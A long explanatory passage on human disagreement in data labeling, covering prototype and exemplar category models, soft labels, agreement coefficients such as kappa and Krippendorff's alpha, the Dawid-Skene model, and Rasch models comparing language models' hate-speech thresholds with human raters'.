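The two theories are the ends of a range, because a person could also summarize a category with several typical cases, or centers. "Dog" might have one center for terriers and another for greyhounds. Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, built image-recognition networks that covered this range, from one center per category to 5,000, one for each training image. The networks learned the features and the centers together. The researchers trained them on a single label per image and used the human splits only for testing.

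To measure how well each model matched people, Singh and colleagues used the kind of loss that developers use for soft labels, where lower is better. In the better of two network designs, the average loss was 0.78 for an ordinary network, 0.57 for the exemplar version, 0.55 for the prototype version and 0.45 for the best intermediate version. About ten centers per category gave the closest match to human uncertainty, and about 25 gave the highest accuracy.

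This is fairly good evidence that models storing a few typical cases per category describe people's judgments better than models storing one average or every example, at least for these images. It also suggests that a network can learn something about human disagreement from single labels if its structure suits the task. But the size of the gain depends on the network. In the second design, every version scored between 0.71 and 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary network.

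Singh and colleagues found essentially no relationship between accuracy and fit to human uncertainty across 90 networks. Two classifiers that score equally well against majority labels can therefore treat borderline items very differently.

In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained one network design both to choose the right label and to learn what images in general look like, varying the weight on each goal. The best match to CIFAR-10H came from a weight of 0.8 on the second goal. Again, the networks never trained on the human label distributions. This fits with the success of prototype and exemplar models, which also represent what the members of a category are like, not only the boundaries between categories.

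Chang Ortega and colleagues report a loss of 0.55 when one group of people predicts another, and they treat this as the lowest achievable loss. Networks in the earlier studies had already reached much lower losses, so it's better not to read 0.55 as a limit. Small groups of people give noisy percentages, which would inflate the figure.

### Training on the human splits

If human disagreement carries information, training on it directly should help. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, trained eight network designs on CIFAR-10H twice, once with the standard single labels and once with soft labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on further CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder set that included animals such as gazelles under "deer" and zebras under "horse". The loss fell much more, by 29%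 and 38% respectively, because the networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when wrong.

Any method that discourages overconfidence might produce some of this benefit. To check, the researchers compared the human labels for individual images with artificial soft labels and with category averages, which record how often people confuse cats with dogs in general but not which cats look like dogs. Training on the human labels for individual images gave the best match to human answers. On new images the advantage was less consistent, and in at least two of the eight network designs the category averages did slightly better than the individual-image labels. Drawing a new single label from the human distribution each time an image came up in training worked about as well as using the full distribution, as expected from the mathematics of the loss.

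The title's claim of robustness needs some qualification. Peterson and colleagues attacked the networks with tiny changes to the images, calculated to cause mistakes. Under a simple attack, soft labels roughly halved the loss and improved accuracy in five of the eight designs. Under a stronger attack, accuracy fell to 0% with single labels and 1% with soft labels. A less confident network has a lower loss even when it gives the same wrong answers, so the halved loss overstates the protection the labels gave. The results do support using soft labels to make a network's confidence more accurate, which matters for a safety filter that blocks requests scoring above a cut-off.

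### Whether language models track typicality

Developers now use language models to label data, so it also matters whether the models' categories have the same internal structure as people's. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values. It compares the problem to dividing juice fairly with a young child who thinks a taller glass always holds more.

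The evidence that language models capture human typicality judgments is mixed. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) found positive but modest correlations between human typicality ratings and the probabilities that early language models assigned to statements such as "football is a sport". Much of the effect also appeared in a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found significant correlations in nearly all the categories it tested, but their strength varied widely. Models that fill in missing words became less certain as items became less typical, as people do, while models that predict the next word, the type behind chatbots, showed the opposite pattern.

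*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 40 models using 1,049 items from the classic psychology studies, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. Grouping the items by the models' internal representations of the words matched human categories much better than chance. But the closeness of each item to its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", had a correlation with human typicality below 0.2 for most models. The highest correlations, up to about 0.4, came from older and smaller models designed to represent text rather than generate it.

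The models are more accurate when examples differ greatly in typicality than when they differ slightly. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) gave models pairs of Italian sentences, one naming an example that people readily think of and one naming an example they rarely think of. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was almost 20 percentage points more accurate on the pairs with the largest difference in typicality than on those with the smallest.

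These studies measured word probabilities or internal representations, mostly of single words, in models from 2025 or earlier. A current chatbot might give very human answers if asked directly how typical a penguin is of a bird. Still, the results show that a model can get the categories right without reproducing the gradations inside them. An AI rater with the same fault would agree with people on clear cases but rank borderline requests in the wrong order.

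### Moral principles as regions around typical cases

The philosopher Martin Peterson (not the Peterson of the image studies) has applied the prototype idea to ethics. His proposal builds on Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, which treats a concept as a region in a space where distance stands for dissimilarity. Peterson takes five principles used in the ethics of technology: cost-benefit analysis, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Each has one or more paradigm cases, such as the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger for precaution. To judge a new case, one finds the most similar paradigm case and applies its principle.

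This is a prototype model without the randomness, because it always assigns a case to the nearest paradigm. Peterson has suggested building such a map into autonomous machines, partly because nobody would have to write down a numerical value for every outcome.

Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Gert-Jan Lokhorst objected that "morally similar" is too vague and subjective to measure. This is another case of criterion differences, since one person may compare two cases by how catastrophic the consequences could be, and another by how fairly people are treated. Shrader-Frechette argued that averaging such answers makes little sense, because people are using one phrase for different concepts.

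In *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, Verheyen and Peterson (2020) tested the proposal on 475 engineering students and kept the answers of the 392 who passed checks on attention, understanding and effort. The students read ten cases, two for each principle, and rated how morally similar every pair was. They also chose which principle should apply to each case. In a map built from the average ratings, the two cases for each principle lay close together, although separating autonomy from fairness required three dimensions. For all ten cases, the most popular choice was the principle the researchers had intended.

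Verheyen and Peterson take this as evidence of a shared moral space and stress that the average ratings had a reliability of 0.99. But an average can be that reliable even when individuals agree little, if enough people are included. In the first of two versions of the survey, the average correlation between two students' ratings was only 0.29. With 173 students, the standard formula for reliability then gives about 0.99 for the average rating. A stable average therefore doesn't show that people use the same criteria, and neither does a stable pooled reward.

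A separate analysis provides a better reply to Shrader-Frechette. It stretched or shrank the dimensions of the shared map to fit each student, and found no student for whom the map was irrelevant. The students seem to have shared some dimensions but weighted them differently.

They still disagreed a good deal about which principle to apply. Their agreement was 0.44 in one version of the survey and 0.47 in the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 9% matched the intended principle on all ten cases. The researchers had chosen these cases as clear examples, so agreement would probably be lower on borderline ones. Verheyen and Peterson also tried keeping just one case per principle, and most of the resulting maps were no better than ones built from shuffled ratings. The data captured short distances between similar cases better than long ones, which is a drawback for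 a method meant to place new cases that may not be close to any paradigm.

The geometric approach can represent borderline cases by degrees. With two paradigms for each of five principles, there are 32 ways to choose one paradigm per principle, and each choice produces a map with different boundaries. If a new case falls under precaution on 24 of the 32 maps, precaution applies to it to degree 0.75. Like the theory that counts acceptable cut-offs for "tall", this method derives the degree from the structure of the concept instead of from a vote.

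### What a test on safety labels would need

None of these studies fits a prototype or exemplar model to safety or preference labels. Verheyen and Peterson come closest, but they map moral similarity and don't predict whether a given rater will call a request harmful.

The models' success with photographs is weak evidence that they would succeed with harm. People struggle with CIFAR-10 images largely because the pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels. A sharper picture would usually settle whether an animal is a cat, but people may still disagree about whether a request is harmful after learning more about it. The image models also used features from networks trained on the same categories that people were choosing between. A developer could similarly use features from a safety classifier, but that classifier would already have learned from majority labels. Finally, 50 judgments give a much more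 precise estimate of the spread than the three to five that a preference dataset typically collects.

To test this directly, a developer could give two groups of raters different sets of examples with the same average severity, only one of which includes a borderline case. Both groups would then label the same requests. If their labels differed mainly on requests similar to the borderline case, that would support the exemplar model. If they labeled alike, the developer could worry less about which examples go into the instructions. Each rater would also need to label the requests more than once, to separate the effect of the examples from the normal variation in a rater's own labels.

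## What agreement statistics measure and assume

Few labeling projects ask the same person the same question twice, so it's rarely clear how much of a split vote comes from raters who would change their own answers. Projects usually report how much different raters agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. But two raters who label every request "safe" without reading it will agree 100% of the time, and if nearly all the requests are safe, people may not notice.

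### Correcting for chance

In *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960), the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed subtracting the agreement that luck would produce. Suppose two raters each call half of a set of requests safe and half harmful. If their labels had nothing to do with the content, both would say "safe" on 25% of requests (0.5 × 0.5) and both would say "harmful" on another 25%, so they would agree half the time. The most they could gain beyond that is the other 50 percentage points. Cohen's kappa is the share of this possible gain that they achieve:

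kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and raters who agree less often than chance get a negative value. Here are two sets of 100 requests, both with 90% raw agreement:

| | Evenly split | Mostly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say safe | 45 | 85 |
| Both say harmful | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first says harmful | 5 | 5 |
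| Only the second says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the mostly safe set, each rater says "safe" 90 times, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18.

The lower kappa partly reflects a real weakness in the labels. When the first rater calls a request harmful, the second agrees 45 times out of 50 in the even set but only 5 times out of 10 in the mostly safe one, which should matter to a developer building a filter. But kappa is misleading as a grade for the raters, because we would expect both columns from the same two people, each mislabeling about 5% of requests at random. In the mostly safe set, only about five requests are then truly harmful, and half of each rater's "harmful" labels are mistakes. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters, so it is a poor way to compare raters across datasets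 with different mixes.

### More raters and ordered scales

Cohen's formula handles two raters and treats every disagreement as equally bad. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, developed a coefficient that works for any number of raters, including when some of them skip items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two ratings in the dataset, whichever items they belong to. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. For unordered labels, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for a numerical scale, it is usually the squared difference.

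Suppose two raters score four requests for harm from 1 to 5, and give 1 and 1, 1 and 2, 4 and 5, and 5 and 5. If any mismatch counts as 1, observed disagreement is 2/4, or 0.5. The eight ratings form 28 possible pairs, of which 22 differ, so expected disagreement is 0.79 and alpha is 0.36. If each mismatch instead counts as the squared difference between the scores, observed disagreement is still 0.5, but expected disagreement rises to 7.4 because most of the possible pairs are far apart, and alpha rises to 0.93. The higher figure is fairer if the developer will use the numerical scores directly. If the developer blocks every request that scores 5, the 4 and 5 count as a full disagreement again, because only one of them would lead to a block.

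A high alpha doesn't show that a scale works, either, because raters can agree by misusing it in the same way. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate nearly 6,000 social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. On the question about violence, the models agreed well, with an alpha of 0.758. They also estimated how hateful a comment had to be before the models moved up from each answer to the next. It should take a more hateful comment to reach "strongly agree" than "agree", but on this question the thresholds were out of order.

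### Two experts and 1,440 responses

Real safety labels show how much these choices matter. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested Arabic language models with harmful prompts, and two experts independently labeled 1,440 of the responses. The chance figures below follow from the other two columns.

| What the experts labeled | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
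| Response safe or unsafe | 85.8% | 50% | 0.714 |
| The same, with three classes | 78.1% | 46% | 0.598 |
| Refusal or not | 90.8% | 72% | 0.669 |
| Variety of Arabic (six classes) | 98.1% | 97% | 0.419 |

The experts agreed more often about refusals than about safety, but kappa is lower for refusals because one of the two answers was much more common. The effect is extreme for the labels recording which variety of Arabic a response used. Nearly every response was in Modern Standard Arabic, so high agreement was likely by chance alone, and disagreement on only 27 responses lowered kappa to 0.419.

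Abdelnasser and colleagues also report two coefficients that define chance differently. One, PABAK, assumes that random raters would use every label equally often. It is higher for refusals (0.817) than for safety (0.717), the reverse of kappa's order. So whether the experts agreed more about refusals or about safety depends on how chance is defined.

Sampling also raised the safety figure. The researchers chose responses so that about half had set off at least one automatic safety classifier, which kept chance agreement near 50%. If the experts disagreed as often on a set where only 10% of responses were unsafe, kappa would be about 0.48, assuming equal error rates on safe and unsafe responses. They would probably disagree less on such a set, though, because more of the responses would be easy to judge.

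Here, adding a third class for "controversial" responses, whose harmfulness depends on context, raised the number of disagreements from 204 to 315. A middle class can reduce disagreement by sparing raters the choice between safe and unsafe on some borderline items. But it also creates two new boundaries, one between safe and controversial and one between controversial and unsafe, and people can disagree about both.

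A third person settled the experts' disagreements to give each response a single "gold" label, and the researchers tested the safety classifiers against these labels. The best classifier matched the gold label on 84.7% of responses. But on the one response in seven where the experts had disagreed, the gold label is the third person's judgment, and some of the classifier's 220 recorded errors may be on those responses.

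For the prompts themselves, the two experts both labeled a random sample of 500 and agreed on whether the prompt was harmful in 94.4% of cases (kappa 0.820). Because agreement was this high, only one expert labeled each of the other 10,254 prompts. If the same rate held, a second expert would have disagreed about harmfulness on roughly 570 of those. The sample gives a good estimate of that number but can't be used to identify which prompts they are.

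### One true class per item

Adjudicators are expensive, so projects with many raters often use a statistical model to settle disagreements. The best-known one comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who applied it to doctors' scores of patients' fitness for anesthesia. The Dawid-Skene model assumes that every item has one true class, which nobody observes. Each rater has fixed error rates: one chance of answering "harmful" when an item is truly harmful, and another of answering "harmful" when it is truly safe. The method estimates the classes and the error rates together:

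1. Give each item a provisional probability of being harmful, equal to the share of raters who said so.
2. Using those probabilities as weights, estimate how common harmful items are and what each rater's error rates are.
3. Recalculate each item's probability. Start with the overall odds of harm, then multiply by a ratio for each rater: how much more often that rater gives this answer to harmful items than to safe ones.
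4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

This works well when each item has a correct answer and some raters are unreliable. A contractor who answers at random gives each answer equally often to harmful and safe items, so the ratio is 1 and the contractor's labels have no effect.

Suppose a model assumes that harmful and safe items are equally common, and that every rater is right 80% of the time on both. Each "harmful" label then multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by 4 (0.8/0.2), and each "safe" label divides them by 4. If ten raters split 6 to 4 in favor of "harmful", the two extra votes make the odds 16 to 1, a 94% chance that the item is harmful. If fifty raters split 30 to 20, the odds are about a million to one, even though the share voting "harmful" is still 60%. When a request is a borderline case on which people really do divide 60 to 40, asking more of them should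 make a developer surer of that split, but the model instead gives a higher probability that the request is harmful.

The model also records the minority's answers as errors. For a cautious rater who says "harmful" to 95% of harmful items and 40% of safe ones, a "harmful" label multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by only 2.4, while a "safe" label divides them by 12. This is a sensible way to use a cautious rater's labels, but the model measures caution against the line most raters draw between safe and harmful, and so assumes that line is correct. Later models of why raters disagree relax some of these assumptions.

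### A fault in the instructions, or information

In content analysis, Krippendorff's field, researchers treat low agreement as a sign that something is wrong with the categories, the instructions or the training of the raters. They rewrite the instructions, retrain the raters and test again. Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. This is reasonable because a result that changes when different people do the labeling may reflect differences between the raters rather than the material they labeled.

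The cut-offs for interpreting these statistics are less well justified. The safety labels in SalamahBench have an agreement score of 0.714, which supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. The same score counts as "substantial" agreement on a popular scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, though they admitted their divisions were arbitrary.

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty attacked the whole approach in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). They listed seven "myths" of human labeling, including that each item has one correct answer, that disagreement is bad, and that more detailed guidelines help. In their own work, they asked online workers which relation a medical sentence expressed between two terms, such as "treats" or "causes". They kept the count for every relation instead of choosing a winner, so that more than one could remain a plausible reading. To score the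 relations, they treated the counts as a vector and divided each count by the vector's length. If 8 votes go to one relation and 6 to another, the length is √(64 + 36) = 10, and the scores are 0.8 and 0.6.

A single coefficient for a dataset does not show the pattern of disagreement, and Aroyo and Welty argued that this pattern helps to identify the source. If workers label one sentence in many different ways, the sentence is probably unclear. A worker who differs from everyone even on clear sentences is probably careless. If workers often choose the same two labels for the same sentences, the labels probably overlap in meaning.

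The two traditions are less opposed than they sound, because they mostly concern different kinds of disagreement. Better instructions can help when a rater has misread the task. In the retests with fish and furniture, careful people who understood the question still differed. Either situation can produce a kappa of 0.6, so telling which one applies to a project requires examining the disagreements themselves.

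### Random and patterned disagreement

When labels are used to train a model, the pattern of disagreement between raters can matter more than the amount. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) used simulated data to show that machine learning can tolerate labels with low agreement if the disagreement looks like random noise. If the disagreement has a pattern, the model learns it along with the real patterns in the data. Its test scores are then higher than they should be, because the test labels contain the same pattern. This can happen even when agreement is 0.8.

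Labels can be useful for training even when raters often disagree. Suppose two raters each mislabel 30% of requests at random, and half of the requests are harmful. The raters agree 58% of the time, and kappa is only 0.16. Yet harmful requests are labeled "harmful" 70% of the time, while safe requests get that label 30% of the time, so a classifier with enough data can learn to tell them apart.

Suppose two raters agree on everything except harmless questions about medicines, which make up 10% of requests. One rater labels all of these questions safe and the other labels them all harmful. Raw agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.80, as in the evenly split set above. A classifier trained on the second rater's labels will block every question about medicines. It may still score 100% when tested on more of that rater's labels.

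Random noise also causes problems. A model needs more data to overcome it, and in the 30% case a well-fitted classifier would never output a probability above 0.7, so a filter set to block at 0.8 would block nothing. But the retests support Reidsma and Carletta's advice to look for patterns, because much of the disagreement there came from lasting differences between people, which a model can learn.

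### When more than one answer is defensible

The form itself can also produce disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three influences on a vote: real differences in how people interpret the question, lapses of attention, and the effect of making raters choose one answer when they consider several reasonable. In symbols,

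O = F(Eθ)

Here θ describes which sets of answers careful raters would endorse, such as {yes}, {no} or {yes, no}. E adds the mistakes raters make, and F describes how raters who endorse both answers pick one. O is the vote the developer sees.

Suppose 20% of people accept only "toxic" as a reasonable label for a comment, 20% accept only "not toxic", and 60% accept either. If two-thirds of those who accept either choose "toxic", the vote is 60% "toxic". The vote would be the same if 60% of people accepted only "toxic" and 40% accepted only "not toxic". Asking raters to mark every reasonable label distinguishes the two populations, because 80% would mark "toxic" in the first and 60% in the second.

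This matters for choosing AI judges, which developers usually approve by checking how often their votes match people's. An AI judge could endorse the same sets of answers as the people in the first population, in the same proportions, but pick "toxic" only one time in six when it accepts either answer. It would then vote "toxic" 30% of the time and appear far too lenient. A judge that never accepts both answers could match the 60% exactly and appear ideal.

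The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by their match with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using sets of reasonable answers. That figure is the worst case, and the comparison assumes that the sets of answers are the right standard. The paper's model of rating also assumes that everyone who accepts both answers picks between them in the same way. A cautious rater may well lean toward "toxic" every time, and the forced choice would then add systematic disagreement.

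Kappa has another drawback for testing AI judges, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It measures agreement within a group, while the developer wants to compare the AI with the group. Their alternative needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples, and checks whether the AI's labels are as good as those of a randomly chosen person, for instance by being as close to the majority. At least one of the six models tested passed on nine of ten datasets. However, an AI rater can do well on closeness to others by always giving the popular answer. Where 60% of people say "harmful", a judge that always says "harmful" matches 60% of them, while a random person matches only 52%. For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test that takes minority opinions into account.

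### Keeping only what people agree on

Another way to deal with disagreement is to filter it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for a benchmark that Anthropic released in August to measure how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. The four discussed the proposal in pairs and then revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair, who had discussed the proposals separately.

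| Preferences kept | Number | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| Strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 19 | 83% |

Before discussion, experienced researchers were barely better than chance at predicting each other's judgments. Discussion alone didn't improve their predictions. It seems to have helped only when researchers came out of it strongly confident, which happened less than a fifth of the time.

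Nineteen comparisons are too few for a benchmark, so Baig and colleagues added pairs of proposals written for different questions. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. For many of these pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so the team estimated human agreement by drawing one score for each proposal from the researchers in the other discussion pair and checking which score was higher. This gave an estimate of 77%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that could be checked directly.

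The team thinks 77% is slightly too low, because people use a five-point scale differently. It may also be too high, because the team used the benchmark's own source data to test which filters raised agreement. The figure describes only the pairs that survived the filters. Before filtering, it was 53%.

The benchmark needs the filters because nobody can grade a model against labels that are close to random. But the filters remove other kinds of disagreement along with mistakes. An AI model sorted the recorded discussions by cause, and attributed 17% of disagreements to someone misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing earlier work, which are mistakes worth removing. It attributed another 23% to different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize, and 21% to giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. The difference in weighting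 is a criterion difference, which more careful reading wouldn't resolve.

The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the benchmark's labels 60% of the time. A future model that reached 77% would match researchers on pairs where at least one of them was confident of a clear winner. Such a model would be useful for screening out poor proposals, but its score wouldn't show how it chooses between two that researchers consider about equally good, or that they rank differently because they want different things from research.

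## Statistical models that separate different thresholds from different criteria

Suppose four raters label two requests to a chatbot. Request B asks how to pick a lock, and request C asks for a cruel joke about a politician. The table shows two ways the raters could split.

| Rater | B, if thresholds differ | C, if thresholds differ | B, if criteria differ | C, if criteria differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
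| 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful | safe |
| 2 | harmful | harmful | harmful | safe |
| 3 | safe | safe | safe | harmful |
| 4 | safe | safe | safe | harmful |
| Share "harmful" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both requests get a 50% vote in either situation, so the majority votes and soft labels are the same. Krippendorff's alpha is also the same, because it depends only on the mix of labels each item receives. The developer can distinguish the two situations only by keeping a record of who gave which label.

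If the raters' thresholds differ, raters 1 and 2 are more cautious, and a developer could give each request one harm score and let cautious and relaxed users choose different cut-offs. If their criteria differ, raters 1 and 2 may be flagging help with crime while raters 3 and 4 flag cruelty. No single score can then work for both pairs, because blocking only B requires B to score higher than C, and blocking only C requires the reverse.

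Real answers are rarely this tidy because people waver. Researchers therefore model each answer as partly random and look for patterns across many items.

### Groups that order items differently

The simplest of these models gives each item a position on a scale and each person a threshold on the same scale:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(position − threshold)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a person's threshold in place of the second answer's score, so an item 1 unit above someone's threshold has a 73% chance of a "yes". The model lets people differ in strictness but assumes that they all order the items the same way. If it were fitted to the four raters whose criteria differ, it would give them all the same threshold, put items B and C at the same point, and attribute the raters' disagreement to chance.

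Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, relaxed that assumption by letting groups of people order the items differently:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (item's position for the group − person's threshold)))

Each group has its own value of a, the number that sets how steeply the chance of a "yes" rises with position. The fitting procedure sorts people into groups by their answers, so the researchers don't need to know who belongs to which group. Disagreement within a group then counts as a difference in thresholds, and disagreement between groups counts as a difference in criteria.

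They applied the model to 250 psychology students in Leuven, who had judged, for each of eight categories, whether each of 24 items belonged. For each category they tried one to five groups, and chose the number using a statistic that rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity.

| Category | Groups | Share of students in each | Correlation between groups' item positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, vegetables, furniture | 1 | 100% | |
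| Sports | 2 | 51%, 49% | 0.91 |
| Tools | 2 | 54%, 46% | 0.89 |
| Insects | 2 | 72%, 28% | 0.79 |
| Fish | 2 | 79%, 21% | 0.73 |
| Sciences | 3 | 46%, 31%, 23% | 0.73 to 0.77 |

Five of the eight categories therefore showed criterion differences as well as threshold differences. The high correlations mean that the groups agreed about most items and differed over a few. In sports, one group placed darts at 0.38 and hiking at −1.25, while the other placed darts at −0.95 and hiking at 0.45. With a set to 1 for illustration, someone with a threshold of 0 would have a 59% chance of saying "yes" to darts in the first group and a 28% chance in the second. For hiking, the chances would be 22% and 61%. Pooling the groups would put both items at a little over 40% and make them look equally borderline.

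To find out what the groups were responding to, Verheyen and Storms had other students list attributes of each category and judge which items had them. Both sports groups gave weight to physical effort. The group that favored darts also gave weight to having rules, being played indoors and being done alone.

Finding only one group for furniture doesn't prove that everyone uses the same criteria for it. Each extra group adds 24 item positions to the model, and the penalty for this complexity can make the method miss a small minority with different criteria. The smallest group it found had 52 members. The method can also create separate groups when people actually vary along a continuum, as Verheyen and Storms acknowledge. On the other hand, the raters were students on the same course who answered in the same auditorium, so a more varied pool might well differ more.

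When researchers already know which groups they want to compare, they can test for criterion differences one item at a time. In *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019) compared Flemish adults under 62 with those 62 and over, using a sample of 1,868 people. They looked for items that two people with the same threshold but from different age groups would judge differently. They found an average of about 3 such items in each 24-item category, whereas random groups would produce almost none. Among women matched for education, older women were more likely to call a scorpion or a spider an insect, while younger women were more likely to call a worm or a maggot an insect.

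Older people also had lower thresholds for fish and vegetables. But the two age groups' item positions correlated above 0.99, so most of the ordering was the same. A developer comparing groups of raters could likewise find that they broadly agree on which items are worse than others but have real differences on a few topics.

### People who change groups

The month-long retest of 60 Leuven students suggests that raters do not always stay in the same group. Verheyen and colleagues fitted a two-group model to each of six categories and treated a student's two sessions as if they came from different people. They added answers from about 250 people in earlier studies because 60 students were too few to give reliable estimates for each group. Between sessions, 73% of the 60 students changed group in at least one category.

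The figure is high partly because each student had six chances to change. Across all students and categories, there were 67 changes out of a possible 360, or 19%. Some of these may be sorting errors, since the model sorted students using only 20 to 24 answers in each session. If it put people in the wrong group 10% of the time, independently in each session, 18% would appear to change even if nobody did.

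The retest is therefore modest evidence that people switch criteria. Still, if one afternoon's labels suggest that a rater cares more about cruelty than crime, a developer should check again later before relying on that result.

### Comments, questions and raters on one scale

Hate speech researchers have used a related model on a much larger scale. In 2019, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, collected ratings of 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Their 11,143 raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was respectful, whether it dehumanized a group and whether it called for violence. The researchers then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It compares the chance of each answer, k, with the chance of the next less hateful one:

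ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = h − d − s − t(k)

- h is how hateful the comment is.
- d is the difficulty of the question, meaning how hateful a comment must be to get a high answer on it. A question about genocide should have a higher d than one about disrespect.
- s is the rater's threshold. Rasch researchers call it "severity", which is confusing here, because a rater with a high s calls fewer comments hateful.
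- t(k) is the extra hatefulness needed to move up to answer k, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree".

Suppose a comment has h = 2, a question has d = 1 and the step to the next answer has t = 0. For a rater with s = 0, the right-hand side is 1, so the higher answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower one. For a rater with s = 2, it is −1, so the lower answer is about 2.7 times as likely. Both answers are compatible with the same h, so neither rater has to be wrong. Kennedy and colleagues point out that raters with very different thresholds should give different answers, and they want each rater to be consistent without requiring raters to agree.

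The model can separate h from s only if raters label some of the same comments. Otherwise, a rater who received the nastiest comments would look like someone who calls everything hateful. So 6 of the 26 comments each rater labeled came from a shared reference set. The resulting scores had a reliability of 94%, both for comments and for raters. This means, roughly, that if the model is right, 94% of the variation in the estimates reflects real differences and the rest reflects imprecision.

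That proviso matters because the model gives each rater only one threshold. Someone who is quick to flag insults to religious groups but slow to flag insults to women has no single threshold, and the model treats the difference as error. Kennedy and colleagues also used measures of fit, among other checks, to remove raters who seemed to give poor-quality labels. This is a sensible way to catch raters who answer at random, but it could also remove careful raters with unusual criteria.

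*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) explains that standard models of this kind also assume that all raters are equally consistent. Generalized versions drop this assumption and estimate how sharply each rater distinguishes between items. They can give less weight to an erratic rater, but a rater who reliably applies different criteria may still look erratic.

### Nine language models on the human scale

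In August 2026, Sachdeva and Boudol used this corpus to compare language models with people. They kept the comment scores and question difficulties from the human ratings and estimated only the models' thresholds and their use of the answer scales. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median person, so they more readily rated comments as hateful. The thresholds also varied between models. Llama 3.3 70B's was −1.27 and GPT-5.4's was −0.18, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds (a correlation of 0.52), closer to people's.

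The gap between people and models also depended on the question, so a developer could not correct an AI rater just by adding a constant. Given their overall thresholds, the models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech and mostly less likely than expected to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, and 65% of people found it dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the models. Another described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models considered it violent, but 75% of people also considered it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the severe questions literally but apply "hate speech" to almost any negative language near a mention of an identity group.

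The scale the researchers built from the models' ratings alone ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. But the order of the questions changed in two places. It became easier for a comment to qualify for "hate speech" and harder for it to qualify for "dehumanizes". A developer who checked only the ranking of comments would miss these changes.

The models' thresholds between one answer and the next were also out of order on the questions about violence, dehumanization and genocide, even though the models agreed with each other on the violence question more than people did. When thresholds are out of order, at least one of the middle answers is never the most likely choice for any comment, so a five-point scale doesn't really work as one. Human raters' answers to these three questions had problems too, and researchers had already merged them into two per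 question for the human scale because that made the measurements work better.

Even a single model's threshold varies somewhat. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to give answers indicating hatefulness, and nearly halved the odds for one of them, GPT-OSS 120B. Thresholds also varied with the group a comment was about. All nine models had lower thresholds than expected for comments about Muslims, and most had higher ones for comments about gay people. These results cover one mostly English dataset, with one answer per model and comment, but they are good evidence that one number is not enough to describe an AI rater's threshold.

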